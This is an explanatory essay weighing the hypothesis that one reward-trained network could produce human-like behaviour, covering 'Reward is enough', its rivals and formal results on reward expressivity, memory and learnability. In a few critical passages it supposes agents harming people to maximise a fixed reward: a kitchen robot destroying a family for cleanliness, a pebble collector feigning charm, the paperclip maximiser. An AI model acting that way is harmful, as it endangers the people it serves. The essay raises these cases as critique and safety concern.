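# Can reinforcement learning with one general network produce human-like behaviour? The evidence and the tests

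## The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis is that one large neural network, able to act differently in different contexts and trained only by reward, could produce the whole range of human behaviour. It comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program tries things, receives a score for the results, and adjusts itself to raise that score. Programs that learn this way have matched or beaten strong human players at backgammon, chess and Go. Researchers disagree about whether the same method, with a larger network and a richer environment, would produce the rest of human behaviour, such as talking, making friends, holding a grudge and learning to cook.

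### How learning from reward works

In a hypothetical test, a small robot starts at the foot of a T-shaped corridor, beside a lamp that glows green or red. The robot rolls forward to the junction, where it can no longer see the lamp, and turns left or right. A charging pad is on the left if the lamp was green and on the right if it was red. A wrong turn ends the run.

The program that chooses the robot's moves is the *agent*. Everything else is the *environment*, which by the usual convention includes the robot's own wheels and camera. At each step the agent receives an *observation* (the camera image) and issues an *action* (forward, left or right). The environment then returns a *reward*, a single number, which here is 1 for reaching the pad and 0 for anything else. Training tries to make the *return* large, meaning the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with later ones counting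 for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and the robot reaches the pad with its third action, the return from the start is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. One wasted step would reduce it to 0.729, so the robot gets a higher return by reaching the pad sooner.

The *policy* is the rule that turns what the agent has observed into its next action. When a neural network computes the policy, the rule is stored in the network's *weights*, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. Training usually starts from random weights. The robot wanders, sometimes hits the pad, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actions that led there more likely. The network's *capacity* is how complicated a policy it can hold, which depends on how many weights and how much memory it has.

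The network needs memory to choose the correct turn reliably. The camera image at the junction is the same whichever colour the lamp was, so a network that receives only the current image has to treat the two cases alike. If the colours are equally common, it finds the pad half the time, for an expected return of 0.405, and making it larger or training it longer won't help. If the network has some record of the past, such as an internal state updated at every step or a mechanism for looking back over earlier images, the lamp's colour can affect the turn, and the expected return rises to 0.81. Such a network is context-sensitive, meaning that with the same weights and the same image, it can act differently depending on what came before.

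Memory also lets a network adapt without further training. Suppose the experimenter swaps the meaning of the colours on some days. A network trained across many such days can use its first run of the day to find out which rule holds, then follow that rule for the rest of the day without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context adaptation.

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) defines an agent by the equation Aₜ = α(Hₜ), where Aₜ is the action at time t and Hₜ is the history of all observations and actions so far. The paper also restricts α to functions that the agent's machinery can compute in the time available, since a brain has a limited number of neurons and an animal chased by a lion has limited time to decide.

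### Three claims and three standards

The hypothesis bundles together three claims, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

The *possibility claim* is that a sufficiently large network trained on some reward would produce human-like behaviour. Taken loosely, this is easy to accept because, as Silver and colleagues point out, a designer can in principle induce any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour. A big enough network rewarded for copying one particular woman's every move would behave very like her, but it would explain nothing about her.

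The *learnability claim* is that reward training would find such a network with a feasible amount of experience and computation. The corridor robot will reach its pad by chance within a few tries, but an agent that starts with random keystrokes and is rewarded only for finishing a good novel will practically never receive a reward. In its strictest form, the claim is about training from scratch, with random initial weights and no human text, demonstrations or labels.

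The *human claim* is that people's own behaviour comes from one general learner trained by reward. This could be false even if the possibility and learnability claims are true, because a machine might learn to do everything people do in a way that no child ever has.

Each claim needs different evidence. Mathematics mostly addresses possibility, and can rule some networks out, as with the memoryless robot. For learnability, the evidence comes from trained agents. An agent's success shows that its task can be learned, but a failure might only mean that the network was too small or the algorithm poor. A language model that learned from human text before any reward training can show that a single network is capable of some behaviour, but that behaviour may come mostly from the text. Comparing one network with several specialised ones helps test whether the learner has to be a single network.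 The human claim requires studying people and other animals: how fast they learn, which mistakes they make, what their brains do when a reward arrives, and what infants can do before reward could have taught them much.

"Human-like" is also ambiguous. It can mean matching people in *competence* (doing the task as well as they do), in *process* (learning and erring as they do) or in *range* (covering as many kinds of behaviour and goals as they do). A system can match people in one of these senses but not the others. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton describe AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and remark that it proves theorems in a manner quite unlike human mathematicians. AlphaProof therefore matches people in competence but not in process, nor in range, because it does only mathematics. *Artificial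 Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* uses the term "strange intelligence" for the general pattern of superhuman ability in some areas alongside errors that few humans would make. If AI systems keep showing this pattern, high scores will be weak evidence that a machine learns or thinks as people do.

### The argument that reward is enough

The best-known argument that reward is the root of intelligence is *Reward is enough*, by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, all then at DeepMind. They hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the single goal of maximising the reward an agent gets from its environment.

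"Reward is enough" contrasts its hypothesis with the older practice of giving each ability its own objective, such as labelling the objects in a picture, parsing a sentence or finding the equilibrium of a game. Its example is a squirrel whose only goal is to avoid hunger. To do that well, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to bury them, remember where they are, and bluff about the location when other squirrels are watching. The world is complicated enough that pursuing one simple goal produces perception, motor control, planning, memory and social skill, without anyone specifying them as separate goals.

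Silver and colleagues apply the same reasoning to each ability. Perception helps an animal avoid mistakes, and how much harm a mistake does depends on what the animal is doing. Misjudging a crocodile, for example, is worse while swimming than while walking. Social skill helps because other creatures are part of the environment, and an agent that can anticipate them collects more reward. Language helps because a creature that understands a shouted warning avoids harm, and one that can give an instruction can get others to fetch things. Silver and colleagues think this also explains why the abilities fit together, since they all developed to serve one goal.

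"Reward is enough" uses AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, as its working example. Earlier Go researchers had studied openings, local shapes and endgames separately, and struggled to combine them. AlphaZero received a reward of 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and learned all of those skills as an integrated whole. It is a good example, but Go is a closed world with fixed rules, and the program could play itself as often as needed.

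The argument is hard to fault as a conditional. If an ability increases the reward available in an environment, and the agent gets close to the highest reward it could achieve, then the agent will show that ability. The difficulty is whether those conditions hold. Real squirrels have lived in their environment for a very long time without inventing writing or agriculture, though either would help them avoid hunger. What an environment "demands" depends on what the learner can already do and how much it can improve from there. The language examples have a similar gap. They show why an agent would learn a language that others already speak, since understanding warnings is useful only where others give them, but they don't explain how a population of such agents would develop a language in the first place.

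Silver and colleagues distinguish maximising reward from learning to maximise it. They conjecture separately that powerful reinforcement learning agents, placed in complex environments, will in practice develop sophisticated intelligence. They offer no guarantee about how much experience this would take. They write that it will depend on the environment, the algorithm and the learner's built-in biases, and that one can construct environments in which learning fails. Their argument therefore doesn't establish the conjecture, though they hope it is true and have some examples of such learning.

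They also argue that the exact reward may hardly matter. An agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects might end up learning about tides, persuading people to help, inventing quarrying machinery and founding a pebble corporation. If this is right, it is encouraging for anyone who wants human competence, but discouraging for anyone who wants the full range of human behaviour. The agent would have a person's skills but none of a person's concerns, and it would be charming only when that helped it collect pebbles. A theory on which almost any reward will do cannot explain why people have their particular mix of wants.

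The argument also doesn't require one general network. Silver and colleagues call their hypothesis "agnostic to the nature of the agent". They allow innate knowledge where a creature has no time to learn (a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion at once), and they allow an agent to pursue reward indirectly, through separate subgoals such as predicting future reward or building a model of the world. Someone could accept all of *Reward is enough* and still expect the successful agent to be made of specialised parts. The further claim that the agent can be one network, with one set of weights and no part designed for a particular ability, needs its own evidence.

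### The rivals

Perhaps the most popular alternative is that prediction or imitation produces most of the behaviour, and reward only refines it at the end. Large language models are the obvious example. They learn mainly by predicting human text, and a single one can write poetry and solve physics problems. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that many researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, and some at DeepMind, think such models can still go a long way. Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, is among those who doubt language models, but he is betting on "world models", which learn to predict how the world will change. Andy Clark and Karl Friston have built influential theories of the brain around prediction.

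One reason to take this view seriously is that a learner has far more information to learn from when it predicts its observations than when it relies on reward alone. The corridor robot gets one informative reward per run but thousands of pixels per step. Silver and colleagues partly grant this, since they expect a good agent to predict its observations as a means to reward. But they object that prediction alone supplies no rule for choosing actions. A robot could perfectly predict what lies down each arm of the corridor and still have no reason to prefer either.

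Silver and Sutton's main argument against imitation is that copying people cannot take a system beyond what people know. This may matter a lot for building a superintelligence, but it is irrelevant to producing human-like behaviour. They concede that imitating humans is "enough to reproduce many human capabilities to a competent level".

Sutton has a better argument on the human claim. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview, he says that no animal learns from labelled examples, because nobody shows it how its muscles should twitch. A pupil who hears that the capital of France is Paris still has to discover which mouth movements produce the word. This seems right, and it counts against copying as the basic mechanism. It doesn't count against prediction, though, because the next sight or sound gives a predictive learner the correct answer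 without a teacher.

Other researchers hold that much of the mind's structure is built in. Noam Chomsky has long argued this for grammar, and the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke for infants' grasp of objects, number and other people. On this view, a general network with random weights is the wrong starting point, because humans learn as fast as they do only by building on a great deal of innate structure. A small recent example from engineering is AlexNot, which Case and Danger built without a neural network and describe in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026). It searches for short programs that explain a visual puzzle, guided by hand-written detectors for "core knowledge". It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. A low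 score with very little computation is roughly what one would expect if built-in structure improves efficiency. Case and Danger favour combining such methods with neural networks over going back to purely symbolic ones.

In defence of reward, Silver and colleagues suggest that evolution itself maximises a kind of reward, reproductive success, and that it set up the baby's brain, which trial and error then turns into the adult's. They may be right, but if everything evolution installed counts as learned from reward, the claim about humans is compatible with everything Chomsky and Spelke believe. The claim has content only if it concerns what a person learns within a lifetime. Sutton is less committed to the blank slate than his reputation suggests. He told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and that they have been enemies only in practice.

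Another possibility is that intelligence needs several learning systems. The psychologists Allen Newell and John Anderson designed cognitive architectures that use different methods for subproblems such as perception and motor control, and many neuroscientists think the brain learns habits, facts and episodes in partly separate ways. The dispute with the one-network view is about *modules*, meaning parts that each have their own weights and learning signal. Silver and colleagues object that the classic architectures lack a common goal to explain why they have those parts and not others. That's a fair objection, but a system with a common goal can still have any number of modules, just as a firm can pursue profit through several departments.

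The remaining rival concerns the reward itself. Peter Vamplew and other researchers who study learning with several objectives deny that a single number can capture what people want. A nurse near the end of a double shift might have a sick child at home, a promise to a colleague and a frightened patient. Expressing her situation as one reward requires an exchange rate between these things, and it isn't obvious that she has one. Silver and colleagues answer that one number can encode weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They treat the broader idea that rewards can represent *all* goals as a separate speculation. How much one number can represent is partly a mathematical question, with formal results on each side. Where a person's reward would come from is a question about innate drives and the brain.

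These positions overlap a good deal. A researcher can consistently believe that infants start with a lot of structure, learn mostly by prediction, and use reward mainly to decide what to do next.

### The current bets

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* turns the 2021 argument into a programme. Silver and Sutton want agents that learn from one long stream of experience, whereas today's systems mostly have short conversations and carry little or nothing from one to the next. The agents would act through sensors, software and machines as well as through text. Their rewards would be *grounded*, meaning that they would come from an action's consequences in the world rather than from a human's judgement of the action beforehand. For example, an agent that suggested a cake recipe would be rewarded when someone ate the cake and liked it.

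In the essay, Silver and Sutton partly retreat from the idea of a single reward. They acknowledge that an agent pursuing one fixed signal doesn't look like something a user could steer, so they propose a second neural network that takes in the user's wishes and the state of the world and outputs the reward. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and for "help me learn Spanish", it might use exam results. The agent still receives one number at a time, but a separate learned network computes that number, and what it measures depends on context. This is sensible engineering, though it moves away from using one network with one reward.

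"Experience" can also include human input. AlphaProof, a main example in "Welcome to the Era of Experience", began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by reinforcement learning. A footnote in the paper observes that a dog learns entirely from experience, and that people are part of that experience. An agent could therefore train without any human dataset and still learn a great deal from humans, which matters for the strict version of the learnability claim.

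Silver left DeepMind at the start of 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that it raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, the largest seed round ever in Europe, and is committed to reaching superintelligence through reinforcement learning. The British government's investment fund, Sovereign AI (2026), describes the aim as systems that learn beyond the limits of human-generated data. Two of the company's private investors, Huang and Lin, put it more strongly in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*: "No pre-training. No imitation." If that is literally the plan, Ineffable is attempting the nearest thing yet to a direct test of learnability from scratch, though a technical description might well be more qualified than an investor's slogan. The public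 record so far covers the company's funding, staff and a computing contract with Google Cloud, and appears to contain no experimental results.

Sutton's venture is smaller and in some ways more critical of the field. He and his former student Khurram Javed launched Oak Lab in July 2026. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* quotes his announcement, in which he called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient". The lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

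Sutton and Javed base this view on what they call the big world hypothesis. They hold that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's knowledge will always be a rough approximation, and has to keep changing to suit whichever part of the world it is in. They therefore criticise language models, whose weights stop changing once training ends, and they don't consider in-context adaptation enough. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and cannot walk, but learn to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet. He takes this to show that a learner has to be able to revise even what has held true for twenty years, and he thinks that requires changes to the weights.

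The lab takes its name from OaK, short for "Options and Knowledge", a design Sutton had presented the year before. *The Oak Architecture*, his NeurIPS abstract, describes an agent in which every component learns continually and every weight has its own adjustable *step size*, which sets how far the weight moves in response to an error. The agent also builds its own abstractions. It constructs a feature of the world, sets itself the subtask of bringing that feature about, learns a skill (an "option") that does so, learns a model of what the skill leads to, and plans with the model. Sutton is one of the leading believers in reward, and reward drives OaK. But the design he describes leans towards the several-systems camp, because it is hardly an undivided network when each subtask gives some part of the agent its own target.

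Sutton doesn't expect one set of weights to do everything either. When the interviewer asked whether a single mind would learn both to swing from branches and to build spaceships, he answered that there would be "a single design" and many minds. Javed added that no one system could ever learn it all. This seems a more reasonable ambition, and closer to the human case, since no one person displays the whole range of human behaviour. But "one general network" could then mean either one trained network or one design that develops differently with different experience, and the hypothesis is much easier to believe in the second sense.

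OaK does not yet exist as a working system. The Decoder reports that Sutton has said it remains out of reach until deep networks can learn continually without losing what they already know. Oak Lab's first research post addresses that problem. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* describes how, in the post, Sutton and Javed extend IDBD, an old algorithm of Sutton's for adjusting step sizes, to neural networks. The standard training method adjusts all the weights in response to each error, so it learns noise along with signal. The new version, NetworkIDBD, learns which inputs help with prediction and concentrates the changes there. In the lab's tests, it found the real pattern in a noisy stream where the standard method failed. This result concerns prediction, which is one part of the agent they have in mind. Sutton also says he treats animal learning as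 an inspiration, not as something his machines have to reproduce.

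## What theory proves about reward, capacity and memory

The possibility claim has a short proof. Suppose π is any behaviour that assigns one action to each history, and the agent receives a reward of 1 whenever its action matches π and 0 otherwise. With discount factor γ, the largest possible return is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. The agent gets this return only by following π at every step; departing from it at the first step leaves at most 9. So every such behaviour is optimal for some reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a version of this for policies that depend only on the present situation. They call the problem "rather trivial" if expressing a task just means making the right policy optimal.

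This reward already contains the behaviour, as did the reward for copying one particular woman. The designer needs a list of what the woman would do in every situation, and anyone with that list could simply run it. The possibility claim is therefore empty unless something restricts the reward. Silver and colleagues accept this, and say they mean the much stronger claim that they illustrate with a squirrel.

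Critics doubt that *Reward is enough* sticks to the stronger version of its claim. Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, complains that the paper defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measures achievement by reward, and then explains intelligence by reward. He compares this to the character in Molière who says that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. He also borrows an example from Chomsky's attack on the behaviourist B. F. Skinner. If someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", the theorist infers that saying "Dutch" was once rewarded in the presence of some feature of the painting. If she had said "hideous", he would have inferred a different feature. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, makes a similar complaint about how reward is used to explain entrepreneurs. The typical innovator earns little from innovating,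 so a defender of reward adds a sense of calling and personal fulfilment to the rewards, and after enough additions nobody can tell what the innovator is maximising.

The charge is right about any version in which the theorist picks the reward after seeing the behaviour, but not about one that names the reward in advance, doesn't list the correct actions, and keeps the reward the same when circumstances change. Glukhov's main example helps to show this. Silver and colleagues imagine a kitchen robot that is rewarded for cleanliness and learns to handle utensils and to persuade children to make less mess. Glukhov replies that it could also maximise cleanliness by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family. They disagree about what a fixed reward would produce, so the claim in that form could turn out to be false.

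### Rewards that ignore the past

Reinforcement learning usually restricts the reward to be *Markov*, meaning that it depends only on the current state of the environment, the action, and perhaps the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* which tasks such a reward can express. They imagined a designer, Alice, who knows what she wants and has to convey it to a learner, Bob, by choosing the rewards.

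Their smallest interesting counterexample has two states and two actions. Suppose that the states are morning and evening, the actions are drinking tea and drinking coffee, and Alice wants Bob to have one of each per day, in either order. She has four numbers to choose: M_tea and M_coffee for the morning, E_tea and E_coffee for the evening. Bob's possible habits then earn, per day:

- tea, then coffee: M_tea + γE_coffee
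- coffee, then tea: M_coffee + γE_tea
- tea twice: M_tea + γE_tea
- coffee twice: M_coffee + γE_coffee

The two habits that Alice likes have the same total reward as the two that she doesn't, because each pair contains all four rewards once. But if both good habits earned more than either bad one, their total would be larger. So no choice of rewards can express Alice's preference, at any discount. Rewards can't express the instruction "always move in the same direction", given to an agent on a grid, for a similar reason.

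Such cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and drew random sets of acceptable policies. In nearly every setting they tried, no Markov reward could express some of the sets, and the share of these sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This makes it harder to explain a person's behaviour everywhere by one simple reward.

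The possibility claim survives fairly easily, though. With a Markov reward, Alice can get Bob to drink tea every morning and coffee every evening, but she can't convey that the other order would be just as good. She can if the state includes a record of the morning's drink, because she can then give a reward of 1 in the evening for whichever drink Bob hasn't had. So the reward, as well as the network, may need a memory. But a reward with unlimited memory could be the copying reward again, and each relaxation weakens the claim.

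How a reward ranks imperfect policies also matters, because no learner finds the best policy in complicated environments. Skalse and Abate therefore think that a reward should reproduce the designer's whole ranking. Under the copying reward, for example, an agent learning to copy a nurse loses one point for saying "hi" where she would say "hello", and one point for giving a patient the wrong drug. A perfect copy is still optimal, but the reward gives an imperfect learner no more reason to avoid the second mistake than the first.

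### The conditions on preferences

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a reward can express. They define a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries, each of which assigns probabilities to histories. In the table, A ≿ B means that A is at least as good as B, and A ~ B means that they are equally good. The mixture pA + (1 − p)C gives A with probability p and C otherwise, and t·A means that event t happens first and A follows.

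| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≿ B or B ≿ A | Any two lotteries are comparable. |
| Transitivity | If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C | Preferences don't go round in circles. |
| Independence | A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C, for 0 < p < 1 | Mixing the same thing into both options doesn't change which is better. |
| Continuity | If A ≿ B ≿ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ~ B for some p | Some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle option. |
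| Temporal γ-indifference | w(t·A) + (1 − w)B ~ w(t·B) + (1 − w)A, where w = 1/(1 + γ(t)) | An earlier event can shrink the gap between two futures but cannot reverse it. |

They proved that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if there is a Markov reward r and a discount γ, which may vary from event to event, such that the value u of a history obeys

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

and the better lottery is always the one with the higher expected value. They have also put the theorem into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

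The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work on games in the 1940s, and they are enough to define a reward of some kind. After each event, the agent receives a reward equal to the increase in the value of its history. These rewards add up to the value of the whole history, but computing them may require a complete record of the past. The fifth condition removes this need. It amounts to u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)], and since γ(t) is never negative, no event can reverse which of two futures is better. Alice's wishes violate this condition because evening coffee is the better choice after morning tea but the worse choice after morning coffee.

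If a goal violates only the fifth condition, a reward that depends on past events can still rank the options as the goal does. No single reward can do this for a goal that violates any of the first four, however much of the past the reward takes into account.

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) suspect that people's goals break some of the first four axioms. Someone might have no view on whether a walk on the beach is better than eating breakfast, without finding the two exactly equal. If they were equal, adding a good cup of coffee to the breakfast would make that person prefer it, and often it doesn't. Abel and colleagues also note that independence rules out some familiar attitudes to risk. They recommend that researchers know what they exclude by writing down a reward and stay open to other ways of describing goals, but they don't conclude that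 researchers should give up reward.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) offers a biological case against independence. An animal wants as much food as possible while keeping its risk of death within a limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe patch yields 1 unit of food with no risk, a rich patch yields 3 units with a 2% risk, and the limit is an average risk of 1%. The animal prefers always using the safe patch to always using the rich one, which breaks the limit. If half of each plan is replaced with visits to the safe patch, the first plan still yields 1 unit, but the second yields 2 units at an average risk of 1%, which is within the limit. The animal now prefers the second plan, although both plans changed in the same way. Its best policy is to choose between the patches by tossing a coin each day, whereas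 an ordinary reward can always be maximised without randomising.

This counterexample is correct but may describe few real animals. Evolution would presumably treat death as a very large loss of future food and offspring, which a single number can represent. Hamidi and Deacon's argument against completeness seems weaker. They observe that neither grass nor the grasshopper is better than the other, since each survives in its own niche. This compares species, so it doesn't show that any one grasshopper has incomparable goals.

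Bowling and colleagues discuss the evidence, mainly from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, that people's choices often violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. They reply that a person can have a coherent goal and pursue it badly. That is reasonable, but if choices don't reliably reveal the reward, anyone who says that reward explains the choices needs another way to measure it.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) treats reward as a kind of notation whose meaning is a preference over behaviour. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and doubling every reward leaves the preferences unchanged. This view seems useful in the dispute over whether reward is expressive enough, because the answer depends on the notation (what can affect the reward, and how the agent adds it up) and on what one wants to express in it.

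### One number or several

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues argue in *Scalar Reward is Not Enough* (2023) that an intelligent agent has to balance conflicting objectives, and that a single reward number is a poor way to do this. Their longer 2021 paper of the same title first shows that Silver and colleagues do mean a single number and regard methods that use several as solutions to special cases. Vamplew and colleagues think the single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with one entry.

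Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if the ranking amounts to a weighted sum of them. The earlier example of the nurse with a frightened patient and a sick child at home illustrates this limit. If staying all evening scores 10 for the patient and 0 for the child, going home scores 0 and 10, and a compromise scores 4 and 4, then no weighting selects the compromise. With weight w on the patient and 1 − w on the child, the first two options are worth 10w and 10 − 10w, and the larger of these is always at least 5, while the compromise is always worth 4. Yet many people would choose the compromise, and tossing a coin between the other two options would still leave either the patient or the child with nothing.

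But a single number can select the compromise if it isn't a weighted sum. Suppose the nurse's reward at the end of the evening is the smaller of the two scores, which is 4 for the compromise and 0 for either extreme. This reward depends on both totals, so memory is again the remedy. A single number can also capture attitudes to risk. Skalse and Abate mention someone who prefers a reliable 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. A reward equal to the square root of the final total would produce that preference (2.24 against 1.66), and it too requires keeping track of the total. Needs that change over time are not a great problem either. Hamidi and Deacon, who criticise the single reward, concede that the state can include hunger and thirst, so that food brings more reward when the animal is hungry.

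Some preferences cannot be represented by any single-number reward. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies an agent that puts safety first, so that no benefit can justify any increase in the chance of disaster. Suppose we try to capture this with one number, scoring the benefit as 1 and a disaster as -1,000,000. The agent will refuse a one-in-ten-thousand risk of disaster to get the benefit, but it will accept a one-in-ten-million risk. A larger penalty only lowers the risk it will accept. Two numbers can represent the preference if the agent compares safety first and uses the second number only to break ties. The preference violates continuity, and the paper builds on an older theorem that dropping continuity leads to ordered lists of numbers like this. It is doubtful that people have such preferences, since parents who sincerely say that nothing matters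 more than their child's safety still accept the risk of driving the child to the beach.

A single reward is harder to fit to a group than to an individual. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example in which two-thirds of the pooled judgements favour the first answer over the second, two-thirds favour the second over the third, and two-thirds favour the third over the first. A reward that matched these majorities would need r₁ − r₂, r₂ − r₃ and r₃ − r₁ all to be positive, which is impossible because they add up to zero. This matters for the standard of range because people in general may have no consistent preferences for a reward to represent, even if each person does.

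A reward made of several numbers can therefore express more than a single number can. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that such rewards can characterise every set of acceptable deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. This doesn't show that people need several rewards. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent with one reward might develop its own internal objectives, but argue that designing several rewards from the start is a more practical way to build an agent. They also raise a safety concern, because the pebble-collecting agent seems to them very similar to the AI in the well-known thought experiment, which makes paperclips at the expense of everything else.

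### What a large network can hold

Even if a suitable reward exists, the network must be able to compute the policy that maximises it. In 1989 George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik and colleagues proved that a network with one layer of hidden units, if it has enough of them, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes. This result is known as universal approximation. With a single input, subtracting the output of one S-shaped unit from that of another makes a bump, and a row of bumps with the right heights can approximate any continuous curve.

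The number of bumps needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Ten bumps might cover one input well enough, but covering ten inputs equally finely takes 10¹⁰, and a camera image has thousands of inputs. Real networks manage with far fewer units because real tasks have structure, which the theorem doesn't address. The theorem also establishes only that good weights exist, and training may never find them.

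Extra units also can't replace missing memory, as in the corridor robot example. A memory of k bits can distinguish at most 2ᵏ histories. If the robot passed 20 lamps and might need the colour of any of them at the junction, it would need 20 bits to tell apart the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible histories.

### Why memory and reward lead to Bayesian learning

In-context adaptation also depends on memory, and theory explains rather well why reward training produces it. A *two-armed bandit* is a gambling machine with two levers. If one lever pays 1 with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, a player who has no memory and doesn't know which is which has an expected reward of 0.5 on every pull.

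Now consider "win-stay, lose-shift", the policy of repeating the last lever after a win and switching after a loss. The first pull still earns 0.5 on average. If it wins, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the player has found the good lever:

P(good | win) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If the player loses, the other lever is the good one with probability 0.8. Whether it wins or loses, its next pull is on the good lever with probability 0.8, so it earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average.

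A network with memory can be trained on thousands of these machines, with the levers in random order each time. Across all the machines on which the left lever has just won, pulling left again earns 0.68 on average and switching earns 0.32, so training makes the network more likely to stay after a win. Bayes' rule would give the same averages, although nobody programs it into the network. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) describes this as turning probabilistic inference into curve fitting. Training slowly averages over the possible machines, and the trained network then uses its memory to update as it plays each new one.

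In longer games, a player with a better memory can earn more. Each pull gives a clue that points to the good lever with probability 0.8. The ideal player keeps a count d, the number of clues favouring the left lever minus the number favouring the right, and the odds that the left lever is good are 4ᵈ to 1. The network needs to remember only this count in a game of any length. After three pulls, the majority of the clues is correct with probability 0.896, so the fourth pull earns about 0.74 on average. Win-stay, lose-shift uses only the last pull, so it stays at 0.68 however many pulls it makes.

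In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) compared trained networks with ideal Bayesian agents on a number of prediction and bandit tasks. The networks behaved like the ideal agents, and their internal structures were similar enough that one could approximately simulate the other. This is good evidence about small tasks with known solutions.

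The result has two limits. First, a network's starting assumptions come from its training tasks, so a network trained only on machines with fixed odds will keep using its earlier count after someone swaps the levers. Second, the result isn't specific to reward. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* gives a recipe for both predictors and reward-seeking agents, so a researcher who thinks human-like behaviour comes mostly from prediction can cite the same mathematics.

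AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is the idealised limit of this kind of learner. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so that simpler explanations count for more. It drops the programs that conflict with its history and takes the action with the highest expected total reward under the remaining ones. AIXI is a clear case of one general learner, with no separate part for vision, language or planning, but no computer can run it exactly. Its weights also depend on the choice of programming language, and Jan Leike and Hutter later showed that this undermines the earlier claims that AIXI is optimal. AIXI is some evidence that a learner with unlimited computation wouldn't need modules, though it is very little evidence about a brain.

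### The price of the first reward

Everything so far assumes that the agent earns some reward during training. Suppose an agent has to make n choices between two options and earns a reward only if all n are right. A random try succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the first success takes about 2ⁿ tries on average. For n = 10 that is 1,024. For n = 40 it is about 1.1 trillion, which would take roughly 35,000 years at one try per second. Every try before the first success earns 0, so training has no reward signal for adjusting the weights, and a larger network doesn't help.

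Roitblat argues that reward can only select among actions that are already available, so a mouse in a cave won't learn to fly like a bat. This doesn't seem to quite apply to an agent at a keyboard, because every novel is a sequence of keystrokes and the agent can press every key. The agent is limited instead by the number of sequences it would have to try.

*Shaping* cuts that number by adding smaller rewards along the way. If the agent earns something for each right choice, and a wrong choice ends the try, it needs at most 41 tries for n = 40, because after each mistake it can take the other option. But the designer must already know all 40 right choices to write those rewards. Abel and colleagues saw a mild version of this effect on a small grid with a goal and a fire. A reward that they computed from the desired policies led a standard learner to a good policy faster than the usual +1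 for the goal and −1 for the fire. They attributed the speedup to the knowledge in their description of the task. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of shaping that leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. This works because the additions cancel over a whole run, apart from a constant that depends on the starting state. The designer still has to know roughly which states are promising.

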